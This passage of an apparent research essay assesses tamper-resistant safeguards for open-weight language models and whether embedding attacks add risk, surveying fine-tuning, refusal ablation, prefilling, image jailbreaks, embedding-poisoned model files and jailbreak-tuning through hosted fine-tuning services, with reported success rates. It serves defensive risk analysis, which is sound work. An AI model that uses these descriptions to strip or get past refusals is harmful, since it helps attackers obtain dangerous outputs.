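Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Then, at each step of a second phase, the training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful text, usually for 64 steps. It measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

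λ₁ · (average over attacks of L_unsafe(A(θ))) + λ₂ · L_ability(θ).

L_unsafe is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, L_ability is high when the model has lost ordinary skills, and the two constants set the balance between them. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how every step of the simulated attack depends on θ. TAR avoids this computation by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can use the gradient at the attacked copy as the gradient for the original.

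The choice of L_unsafe mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on hazardous text, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many tokens. For refusals, they rewarded the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

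SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the attacker train the model but makes the training destructive. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model until the two point in opposite directions as far as possible. A fine-tuning step on harmful data moves the weights by −η g_h, where η is the learning rate, and this changes the ordinary loss by about

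−η (g_h · g_b) = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If both have length 1 and cos φ is −0.8, each step lowers the harmful loss by η and raises the ordinary loss by 0.8η. The attacker gets a more compliant model that is steadily forgetting how to write. A second part of SEAM's loss pushes the model away from harmful answers at the start, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage, and a third part rewards refusals.

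Embedding attacks and prefilling leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot trigger SEAM's damage or produce the altered weights that TAR trains against. Refusal ablation does change the weights, but it calculates the change from average activations rather than following the harmful gradient. TAR and SEAM could still strengthen refusals as a side effect, but neither is designed to stop attacks through the input, and Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their threat model.

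### How well the block holds

TAR's own results were much better for hazardous knowledge than for refusals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 70.5% of a set of hazardous-biology questions correctly without a safeguard and 28.1% with TAR, where guessing would score 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while four other methods of suppressing the knowledge averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR hardly blocked attacks on refusals, since five fine-tuning attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary model. These averages also overstate how well any safeguard works, because a real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best.

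In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the published attacks on TAR's biology version five times each, changing only the random seed. Two of the attacks had originally failed completely and the third had partly succeeded. This time, the best of the five runs for each attack brought accuracy back above 60%. They traced the failures to very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they began the attack with smaller steps, it succeeded far more consistently. TAR seems to have made fine-tuning unstable, but fine-tuning could still recover the knowledge.

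Qi and colleagues also found that the TAR model could reveal hazardous knowledge without any further training. Its first public version scored about 25% on the biology questions when they were given as plain text, but more than 45% when they were put in the model's usual chat format. An updated version closed this gap, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on grade-school maths, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

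TamperBench, the benchmark from the third section, shows a similar pattern for refusals. The strongest attack on the public TAR model reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 on the undefended Llama 3. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, against about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. The best was Booster, which cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after they tuned its settings. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of the tuned defences still allowed a score of at least 0.82. Such a defence may protect people who loosen a model's refusals by accident, but it wouldn't stop someone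 doing it deliberately.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, tracked models throughout 500 steps of fine-tuning and multiplied safety by ability at each checkpoint. TAR came last of 11 models, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average ability of 0.144. Safety here is the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model got wrong, so TAR got about 8% right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to give answers in the expected form, which this measure counts as safe.

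SEAM did better in its designers' tests. Wang and colleagues ran 11 fine-tuning attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model protected with SEAM, and none produced a model that was both harmful and reasonably capable by their thresholds. In a separate test with kinds of harmful request not used in SEAM's training, the most aggressive attack left the model with a harmfulness score of 0 and cut its average ability from 50.9% to 26.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried hiding harmful examples among ordinary ones, which might protect the model's general ability. With 10% harmful data, the harmfulness score was 9.1%, compared with 50.9% for the undefended model.

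Kuo and colleagues got a very different result with the same share of harmful data on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Fine-tuning succeeded 73.4% of the time against SEAM and 76.6% against the undefended model. The two studies differ in their models, their judges, the data behind their versions of SEAM, and the amount of fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues went through 1,000 examples 20 times, for a total of 20,000, while the standard attack by Wang and colleagues processed only 1,000, in 250 batches of 4. SEAM may well survive a short attack but fail under a long one, since a long attack gives the ordinary examples more time to repair the damage that the harmful ones do.

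Fine-tuning still works on these models, though TAR weakens it somewhat. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the most that other researchers have confirmed in tests is several hundred.

### Ablation and prefilling against hardened models

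If a future version of TAR or SEAM did stop fine-tuning, an attacker would next want to know whether ablation or prefilling still worked, since both take less skill than an embedding attack. Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that each version of Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled.

| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
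| Ordinary refusal training | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 or 77 |

SEAM barely slowed ablation. For TAR, the paper gives two incompatible success rates for what it describes as the same search, 33% in the main results and 77% in a later breakdown. The 77% figure fits better with the rest of the breakdown, because a search over only 20 randomly chosen settings succeeded 66% of the time there. Oddly, the TAR-hardened model fulfilled 29% of the requests without any attack, about four times as many as the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues had seen the same side effect in TAR's biology version, which complied with more harmful requests than the model it came from.

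The scoring makes ablation look stronger than a single altered model would be. Kuo and colleagues ablated each of the model's 32 layers separately at three strengths, producing 96 altered models. They counted a request as fulfilled if any of the 96 fulfilled it. Against SEAM on HarmBench, one randomly chosen setting succeeded 5% of the time, and the best setting on a separate set of requests succeeded only 8% of the time. The best five settings together reached 90%, so an attacker would need a handful of altered copies, which is a minor obstacle. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, one well-chosen setting was enough to reach 84%.

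Against TAR, the 96 attempts may account for much of the increase. One random setting succeeded 30% of the time, about the same as with no attack. Sampling 96 answers from the unaltered TAR model would help separate the effect of ablation from that of repeated attempts, but the paper doesn't include that control. TAR's resistance also varied between models. On BeaverTails, a third collection of requests, ablation succeeded 16% of the time against a small Llama model with TAR and 76% against a small Gemma model with TAR.

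Prefilling alone was weak on the larger models, but combining it with ablation can work better than either method alone. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model defended with SEAM, prefilling succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests, ablation on 41% and the combination on 80%. Against TAR, the combination sometimes did worse than ablation alone.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reached a similar conclusion with three other models: Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B (whose developers built safety into its pretraining), and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The study combined prefilling with malicious system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation) and separately removed the refusal signal, and it reports substantial increases in harmful responses.

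Neither study included an embedding attack, so their evidence about such attacks is indirect. It is still strong, because someone who can get past SEAM with a few matrix edits has little reason to write an optimiser for input vectors.

### Closing the ablation route too

A developer could also train against ablation. Kuo and colleagues proposed ART (abliteration-resistant tuning) for this, borrowing TAR's idea of simulating the attack during training. At regular intervals, ART computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the direction whose ablation makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely after that ablation, while a second loss preserves the model's refusals. A developer can use ART alone or on top of TAR or SEAM. The table shows success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B, with the attacker's better option in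 the last column.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Refusal ablation | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% | 76.8% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The last column limits how much an embedding attack could add. On the undefended model, even an attack that never failed would raise the success rate by only 1 percentage point. With TAR and ART together the limit is 33 points, and it would be lower if fine-tuning and ablation worked on different requests, since the attacker could use both. The fine-tuning in this test was also fairly mild, with 90% of the data coming from film reviews. (As usual, the judge matters. In another experiment with a different judge, Kuo and colleagues put ablation against TAR on BeaverTails at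 26%, not 83%.)

Brugere and colleagues tested ART independently, along with a defence of their own called INSEP. ART teaches the model to survive the removal of a refusal direction. INSEP tries to stop the attacker from finding a useful direction in the first place. It measures how well harmful and harmless requests separate along the refusal direction,

d = (m_h − m_b)² / (s_h² + s_b²),

where m_h and m_b are the average positions of the two groups and s_h² and s_b² are their variances. With averages of 6 and 2 and variances of 1, d is 8. Moving the averages to 4.5 and 3.5 reduces it to 0.5, and the difference between them then tells the attacker much less. INSEP trains d down while keeping the model's normal answers and refusals. It also trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening, which addresses prefilling directly.

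The next table shows harm scores from 0 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations. Circuit-breaker training changes the direction of the model's activations on harmful requests, which is meant to disrupt a harmful answer even after the model has begun it.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic | Prefilling |
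|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

ART stopped the kind of ablation it had trained against, but Heretic's automated search got around most of that protection, and prefilling worked better against ART than against the undefended model. INSEP is the first of these defences that appears to block both ablation and prefilling. That result is tentative because INSEP's designers ran the test, and the attackers mostly estimated the refusal direction from the same kinds of prompt that INSEP had trained on. Brugere and colleagues also left out fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. As long as fine-tuning still works, an attacker facing INSEP has no reason to prefer an embedding attack. Embedding attacks would be much more likely to add risk against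 a model that combined INSEP with an effective block on fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that the two can coexist in one model.

### Embedding attacks on hardened models

There is less evidence on the embedding attack itself. Hossain and colleagues ran theirs on five versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, hardened with TAR, LAT, circuit breakers, CRL (an extension of circuit breakers) or ReFAT (which simulates refusal ablation during training). Its effect on models of this size was comparatively mild, and it cannot have scored above the maximum for any attack, which was 0.76 on TAR and 0.87 on CRL. Across all 21 models in the benchmark, jailbreak-tuning that pits the model's helpfulness against its refusals averaged 0.84, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning averaged 0.81.

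This is only modest evidence against the idea that hardening a model gives embedding attacks an advantage over fine-tuning, because the benchmark ran the embedding attack with fixed settings. Hardened models are where a weak embedding attack is most likely to fail while a better-tuned one succeeds.

Circuit breakers show the danger of judging a defence by weak attacks. They had looked strong against attacks through the input, but Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that embedding attacks broke circuit-breaker models. Similarly, individual attacks by Schwinn and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on every model they tried, including two hardened ones. A determined attacker can probably use an embedding attack to get a compliant response from most models that rely on hidden or redirected knowledge, regardless of the TamperBench scores.

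An attacker didn't need an embedding attack to defeat circuit breakers. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, fine-tuning succeeded 84.8% of the time against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% against the same model with only its ordinary refusal training. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence did nothing against standard ablation. Breaking them this way was important for anyone relying on circuit breakers to stop input attacks, but it added little to what someone with the weights could already do.

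LAT shows that ablation can also outperform attacks through the input. LAT disturbs a model's activations during training, which is closer to an embedding attack than anything in TAR or SEAM, so it is a natural defence against optimised vectors. On Qwen2.5-7B, it nearly eliminated harm from prefilling, but ablation with Heretic worked as well as it did on the undefended model. A developer who defended only against attacks through the input would leave the model open to ablation, the easier route.

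### Knowledge that the model never learned

All these safeguards share the weakness that the model still contains what the attacker wants. Developers can avoid this by removing hazardous text before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) presents this kind of filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, and Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the approach as successful. They also suggest that carefully chosen training data might explain why Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first in their ranking. However, they did not test this, and their ranking multiplies safety by ability, so greater ability also raises a model's score.

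Filtering changes what an embedding attack can achieve in principle. Let F be a fact, such as the winner of a village chess tournament with four players, and Y the model's answer. The answer depends on the weights θ, the request x, the attack's vectors v and some random sampling. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, says that

I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; θ, x, v),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the training data held no clue to the winner, and neither the request nor the vectors contain one, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the left. An attacker can optimise v until the model begins "Sure, the winner was" every time. The model will then confidently name one of the four players, and it will be right a quarter of the time.

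Refusal training doesn't have this property, because θ still reveals F and the attack only has to elicit it. In practice, most methods for making a trained model forget don't have it either. Che and colleagues restored much of the suppressed biology knowledge with a single round of fine-tuning on a few texts, and the first TAR model output some of it when the questions came in a different format.

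A filtered model can still end up with the information in three ways. It may work the information out from related material, just as a model that has never seen 17 × 24 can still multiply, so the filter has to remove enough of that material too. The filter may also miss some documents. Finally, the attacker can supply the information. The 20 vectors in the earlier example take up 164 kilobytes, enough in principle to store a long document, but the attacker would need the document first and could paste it into the prompt with far less effort. The attacker could also fine-tune the model on the document, which can teach skills that a few vectors cannot. Fine-tuning therefore has a clearer advantage over embedding attacks on a filtered model than on an ordinary one.

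A fair test of a filtered model counts only the first answer, because repeated attempts can succeed by chance. If a question has four possible answers and the attacker gets 20 independent random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. On such questions, a cumulative success rate of the kind that Schwinn and colleagues report would be close to 100% even if the model had none of the relevant knowledge.

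Filtering also differs from early safety training because it protects a model by keeping harmful knowledge out of it. SafeLM's developers introduced safety during pretraining, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* still found its safeguards brittle under ablation or prefilling. Filtering works only for topics that developers can separate from the rest of the training data. They could, at least in principle, remove a narrow area of advanced biology, but removing everything that helps a person write a threatening letter would leave the model unable to write letters at all. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so they cannot add this protection to a finished model.

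### When an embedding attack would be the cheapest open route

An embedding attack is the best option only if the model still has the harmful knowledge or skill and its safeguards withstand ordinary rewording of requests, as well as long and well-tuned fine-tuning, automated ablation, prefilling and combinations of these. The embedding attack must also succeed and produce answers accurate enough to use. None of the hardened models above is known to meet these conditions, mostly because fine-tuning or ablation still works on them.

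The alternatives can remove most of the embedding attack's marginal risk without working perfectly. In the example with 100 questions, if ablation yielded 67 usable answers and the embedding attack yielded 85, the marginal risk would fall from 55 answers to 18.

Attackers can also use a different model. Someone blocked by the TAR version of Llama 3 could download the original, which is more capable and has ordinary refusals that Heretic can remove in under an hour. Embedding attacks on a hardened model therefore add risk beyond fine-tuning only if no unprotected model of similar ability is available, including older releases and altered copies of competitors' models. This is much more likely for a new model that is clearly ahead of other open-weight models, and the added risk would last only until a less protected model caught up. Until then, one skilled person could package a universal attack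 for everyone else to use.

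## Do embedding attacks threaten hosted models whose weights are out of reach?

An attacker might want help from a hosted model that is more capable than any they can download. Such a model's service normally accepts text rather than vectors, which prevents an embedding attack. Even if it accepted vectors, the attacker would need the weights to compute the gradients used to find the right ones.

The second obstacle, the lack of gradients, would remain even if the service accepted vectors. An attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and measuring the loss, but the 20 vectors in the earlier example contain 81,920 numbers, so a single step would take about 82,000 requests. Other methods that work without gradients need far fewer requests, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, acknowledge that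 these generally perform worse than gradient-based methods. The attacker would also need to see the probability of the target opening. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, vLLM reports at most 20 token probabilities per position by default. If "Sure" isn't among the 20 most likely first tokens, the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped.

There are five ways around one or both obstacles:

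| Opening | What the attacker submits | Source of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by an attacked open model | Ordinary text | The open model |
| A service that accepts vectors | The vectors themselves | A public copy of the same model, if there is one |
| Image or audio input | Pixels or sound, which the model turns into vectors | Open models that stand in for the target |
| An altered model file | A file that the host loads | None needed |
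| A fine-tuning service | Training examples | The operator computes them |

Fine-tuning or ablating an open model doesn't affect a hosted one, because only the attacker's copy changes. An attack through the input could in principle carry over to the hosted model, so embedding attacks might have an advantage over fine-tuning and ablation there that they mostly lack on open models.

### Turning vectors into text

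Replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token doesn't work, probably because even that token can be far from the vector. Schwinn and colleagues had more success getting the attacked model to write text attacks. They optimised a universal embedding attack on Llama 2 with half of the HarmBench requests and had the attacked model write 200 text attacks for each request in the other half, one at every step of the optimisation. These attacks had a success rate of 43.6%. Without the vectors, Llama 2 generally declined to write any, and the rate was 0%.

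Schwinn and colleagues name only Llama 2 in this experiment, so it seems to have been both the writer and the target. They suggest that embedding attacks could transfer to proprietary models in this way, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The success rate may also depend on a large number of tries. If it counts a request as fulfilled when any of the 200 attacks worked, and the attempts were independent, each attack would need to succeed only about 0.29% of the time:

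1 − (1 − 0.00286)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.436.

Someone can make 200 attempts on their own computer unnoticed, but the operator of a hosted model could spot an account that keeps sending versions of the same forbidden request.

To measure marginal risk, the attacked Llama 2 should be compared with an ablated model rather than with the unattacked Llama 2. The vectors let the attacker use Llama 2 to write jailbreaks without it refusing, but ablation also removes refusals, and anyone can download an ablated model. Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether a model under an embedding attack writes better jailbreaks than an ablated one, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

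An attacker can also search for text directly with GCG, a gradient-based suffix search that produces real tokens anyone can paste into a hosted service. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result in which a GCG attack optimised on the open model Vicuna raised a score for harmful, helpful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Those models are long out of date, but the result is direct evidence of transfer to hosted models, which the embedding-based method lacks.

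### Services that accept vectors

In a March 2026 position paper, Yang and colleagues at Salesforce argue that model providers should accept vectors from customers. Businesses need to adapt hosted models to many changing tasks, but in their view long text prompts are brittle and fine-tuning is slow. A short set of optimised vectors could adapt a model without changing its weights. In their test on a sentiment task, optimised text prompts stopped improving after a small amount of training data, while optimised vectors kept improving with more.

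Yang and colleagues also argue that accepting vectors as input would not create a fundamentally new attack surface. They assume attackers can send requests and read the outputs but cannot see weights, gradients or activations, and that the operator limits and monitors requests. An attacker can then learn only what appears in the outputs, whether the input is text or vectors. Vectors might make an attacker's search more efficient, but they would not let the outputs carry more information. Yang and colleagues say they are not claiming a formal proof of equal risk, although they later call the text and vector interfaces "risk-equivalent" under comparable access.

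This argument is better suited to leaks of private information than to harmful answers. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can carry at most

500 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 8,500 bits,

or about a kilobyte. The limit is the same for a refusal, a poem and a set of dangerous instructions, so it reveals nothing about which of them the model will write. For an attacker with a limited budget, that depends largely on how efficiently they can search, which the argument sets aside.

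The black-box assumption fails when the hosted model's weights are public. An attacker can download the model, optimise the vectors on their own hardware and send the finished attack in a single request. Limits on the number of requests don't help, because the attacker doesn't need the service to find the vectors. Yang and colleagues optimised their own vectors with gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose weights are public. They present this as an upper bound on what vectors can do and expect customers to use methods that need no gradients.

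It is less clear how much risk this adds, because the same attacker could run an ablated copy of the model at home. An attacker might still want to use a hosted version for three reasons. They would need expensive hardware only for the optimisation, since the operator's machines would generate the answers. The service might be connected to private data or tools that a home copy lacks. A filter on requests cannot interpret optimised vectors, although a filter on the answers would still work.

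The attack might work even if the operator has privately fine-tuned the public model. Gupta and colleagues optimised sets of 80 vectors to jailbreak one model and tried them on others with the same embedding dimension. The vectors almost never worked on independently developed models. The researchers then made 13 versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on three datasets for up to 800 steps. Many of the attacks optimised on one version worked equally well on another.

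Their explanation starts with a simple network that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a fixed vector of weights. A second network can compute the same function with rotated internal vectors if it rotates w to match, so any text that fools the first network also fools the second. But if the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation.

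If w and δ are both (1, 0), δ changes the first output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ = (0, 1) and the second output doesn't change. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network averages about 1.2% of the effect on the first in size, and is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation and that their attack results varied a lot with the random seed. But their measurements fit the explanation. The average cosine similarity between internal vectors was above 0.9 for pairs of fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independent models. Vectors optimised on an open model are therefore unlikely to work on a separately developed proprietary one. A service that accepts vectors and runs a lightly fine-tuned open model is a much better target.

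Hosted services that accept embeddings are probably rare. Yang and colleagues say that current services mostly take text prompts, and vLLM's option to accept embeddings is off by default. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a security flaw in how some older versions handled this option. Maliciously constructed embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and potentially let the sender run code on it. Operators therefore have an ordinary security reason to leave the option off.

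However, the feature has become more flexible. An earlier version of vLLM accepted vectors only through its Completions interface, which continues a given text. The current version also accepts them anywhere in chat messages, mixed with ordinary text.

An operator can keep some of the benefits of embedding inputs without accepting customers' own vectors. NVIDIA describes a proxy that converts text into embeddings and passes them to the model. If the operator runs the proxy and customers can send it only text, they cannot submit vectors that match no token.

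### Images and audio

Many hosted models accept continuous input in the form of images. In a common design, an image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps them into the language model's embedding space. An attacker can change the vectors that the language model receives by changing the pixels, though only to values that some image can produce. The usual attack minimises the same loss as an embedding attack, with a target opening for the model's reply such as "Sure, here is", while keeping the change to each pixel small. Audio could in principle be attacked the same way, since a recording is also a list of numbers that the model encodes, but the studies below tested only images.

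Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimised images could make open vision-language models produce harmful text. This left open whether the same image would work on a model whose gradients the attacker could not compute. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they had been optimised on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on others. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

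Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between closely related models. In one test, the models started from identical components and trained on overlapping data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised on. Optimising an image on eight very similar models gave almost complete transfer to most of the related models they targeted. They stress that they are not claiming that transferable image attacks don't exist.

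Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the projector, which gives each model its own way of representing images. Their attacks did transfer when they skipped the projector and altered the image vectors just before the language model. This is essentially an embedding attack, which users of a hosted model can't carry out because they can submit only an image.

Later attacks on hosted models have had very mixed results. Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found that image attacks tend to depend on fine details specific to one model, and changed the optimisation to discourage this. They used a 7-billion-parameter open model as a stand-in for the hosted models and made 100 different images for each request. With all 100 tries, the attack succeeded on 1–3% of requests against GPT-5, 1–5% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 6–19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the benchmark. With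 a single image, the success rate on one benchmark was 0–3%. The main comparison doesn't test the models on an unaltered image 100 times, so some of these successes may not be due to the attack.

*Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates. Its attack shuffles the words of the request, asks the model to begin with "Sure, here is", and adds an image optimised on three open models. It also checks the hosted model's answers and tries again if they aren't harmful enough. The table shows the attack's success rates with and without its two main parts.

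| Hosted model | Full attack | Without the optimised image | Without shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 70.7% | 42.9% | 55.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.0% | 40.4% | 51.9% |

The optimised image raises the success rate by 25 to 28 percentage points, but the attack still succeeds on at least 40% of requests without it. These rates overstate the attack's success, because it keeps the answer that the judge scores highest and the same judge then decides whether it succeeded. One answer that received the maximum harmfulness score was a generic list of adult product types. Lan and colleagues also found that blurring the image before it reaches the model weakens the attack, which gives operators an easy partial defence.

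The two studies' results are compatible if the attack's access to feedback explains much of the gap between them. Lin, Paren and colleagues optimised their images without querying the target model and left the harmful request in plain words. Lan and colleagues also changed the text and used the hosted model's answers to guide the search. The two studies also tested different models on different benchmarks.

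Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, rely on feedback too. They look for a continuous curve of altered images connecting two that work. On one open model, all 21 images sampled from the curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same endpoints. To make the images transfer, they train two small classifiers on a target's past responses, one to predict whether the target will answer an image and the other to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Their success rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 25 and 27 percentage points higher than those of FigStep, an older attack that writes the harmful request inside an image. This is decent evidence that image attacks still work on hosted models from 2026. However, the attack has to learn from the target's responses, which gives the operator something to detect.

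A company may also make these attacks easier by releasing an open-weight model from the same family as its hosted model. Lan and colleagues found that attack images worked considerably better when the stand-in model and the target came from the same family, although they tested this only on open-weight targets.

Optimised images transfer more reliably when they only have to change what a model recognises in the picture. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7 for an attack that appears to have the same aim. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*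 (2026) tested a similar attack on 15 leading models from seven companies. These attacks probably transfer because separately trained image encoders learn similar features for a dog, whereas making a model begin its answer by complying depends on how its particular projector and language model process the image. A wrong description can be dangerous, for example if the model controls a device, but it doesn't stop the model from refusing requests.

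Image attacks are the closest thing to an embedding attack on today's hosted models, but they depend little on embedding attacks on open models. The attacker optimises pixels from the start and doesn't need to find unconstrained embedding vectors first. A ban on publishing embedding attacks would therefore not prevent image attacks.

### Model files altered before a host loads them

Someone could also plant the attack in a model file and wait for a host to load it. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model package with hidden code that slightly shifts the embeddings of certain risky words without changing the weights or the user's text. As the shift grows, the model typically refuses at first, then gives a harmful answer, then misunderstands the question, so a simple search without gradients can find a shift size that produces harmful answers. Across six open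 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the method succeeded on an average of 96.4% of 150 harmful requests.

This attack cannot reach a proprietary model unless someone can tamper with the operator's files. Hosts that download open models from public sites are at risk only if they run the code that comes with those models. According to Red Hat, vLLM's setting for trusting such code is off by default. Yuan and colleagues correctly say that the attack leaves no trace in the weights or the prompt, but anyone can inspect the code in the package.

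The embedding shift also adds little to what the attacker could already do. If a host runs a stranger's code, that code may be able to steal data or load different weights, which is worse than answering some forbidden requests. If the host doesn't run the code but fails to check the weights, the attacker could upload an ablated model under a misleading name. The hidden code helps the attacker only when a host compares the weights with the official version and ignores the other files. Checking every file in the package would remove that advantage.

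### Hosted fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service removes both obstacles. The customer uploads example conversations as ordinary text, and the operator computes the gradients on the real model and gives the customer access to the altered version. The customer never sees the weights, but doesn't need an open stand-in or have to rely on an attack transferring from it to the real model.

The 2025 paper *Jailbreak-Tuning* introduced a fine-tuning method that later did well in TamperBench. It reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied with requests for help with cyberattacks and other serious crimes after being fine-tuned with this method through commercial services. It also noted that moderation systems had blocked earlier attacks of this kind. This result is much stronger evidence of a danger to proprietary models than anything on embedding attacks, because the method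 changed the hosted models themselves.

Operators of hosted models have more control than developers who have released their weights. They can screen the training examples, test the altered model before the customer gets access, filter its answers, and restrict the service to customers whose identity they have checked. They can also withdraw the altered model or close the service. None of these measures is certain to work. Tests by Kuo and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can remove refusals even when most of the data is harmless, so an operator has to catch individual harmful examples, which jailbreak-tuning can disguise with unusual phrasing.

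Uploaded vectors would be even harder to screen than training examples, which are text that a person or a filter can read. A vector is a list of numbers whose effect is unknown until the model runs. A provider that wanted to offer the customisation that Yang and colleagues propose could instead optimise the vectors itself from the customer's examples. It could then screen those examples as it would for fine-tuning, and customers could not upload vectors optimised elsewhere.

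For a proprietary model, a fine-tuning service open to the public is a greater concern than an embedding attack. If the operator offers no fine-tuning or controls it tightly, attacks through image inputs or ordinary text are more realistic concerns. Embedding attacks become a serious concern mainly when a host accepts embedding vectors from strangers and runs a public model or a close relative of one. That host can remove the risk by turning off the one option that accepts vectors.

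## Should resistance to embedding attacks be a condition of release?

An operator can stop accepting vectors from customers, but a developer cannot take back published weights, so any test meant to prevent a dangerous release has to come before it. A developer could run an embedding attack and release the model only if it keeps refusing. OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the refusals from gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and measured what the model could do without them.

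### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, good training software and the expertise to collect specialised data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They wanted to estimate the worst case, so this attacker has far more resources than a typical Heretic user.

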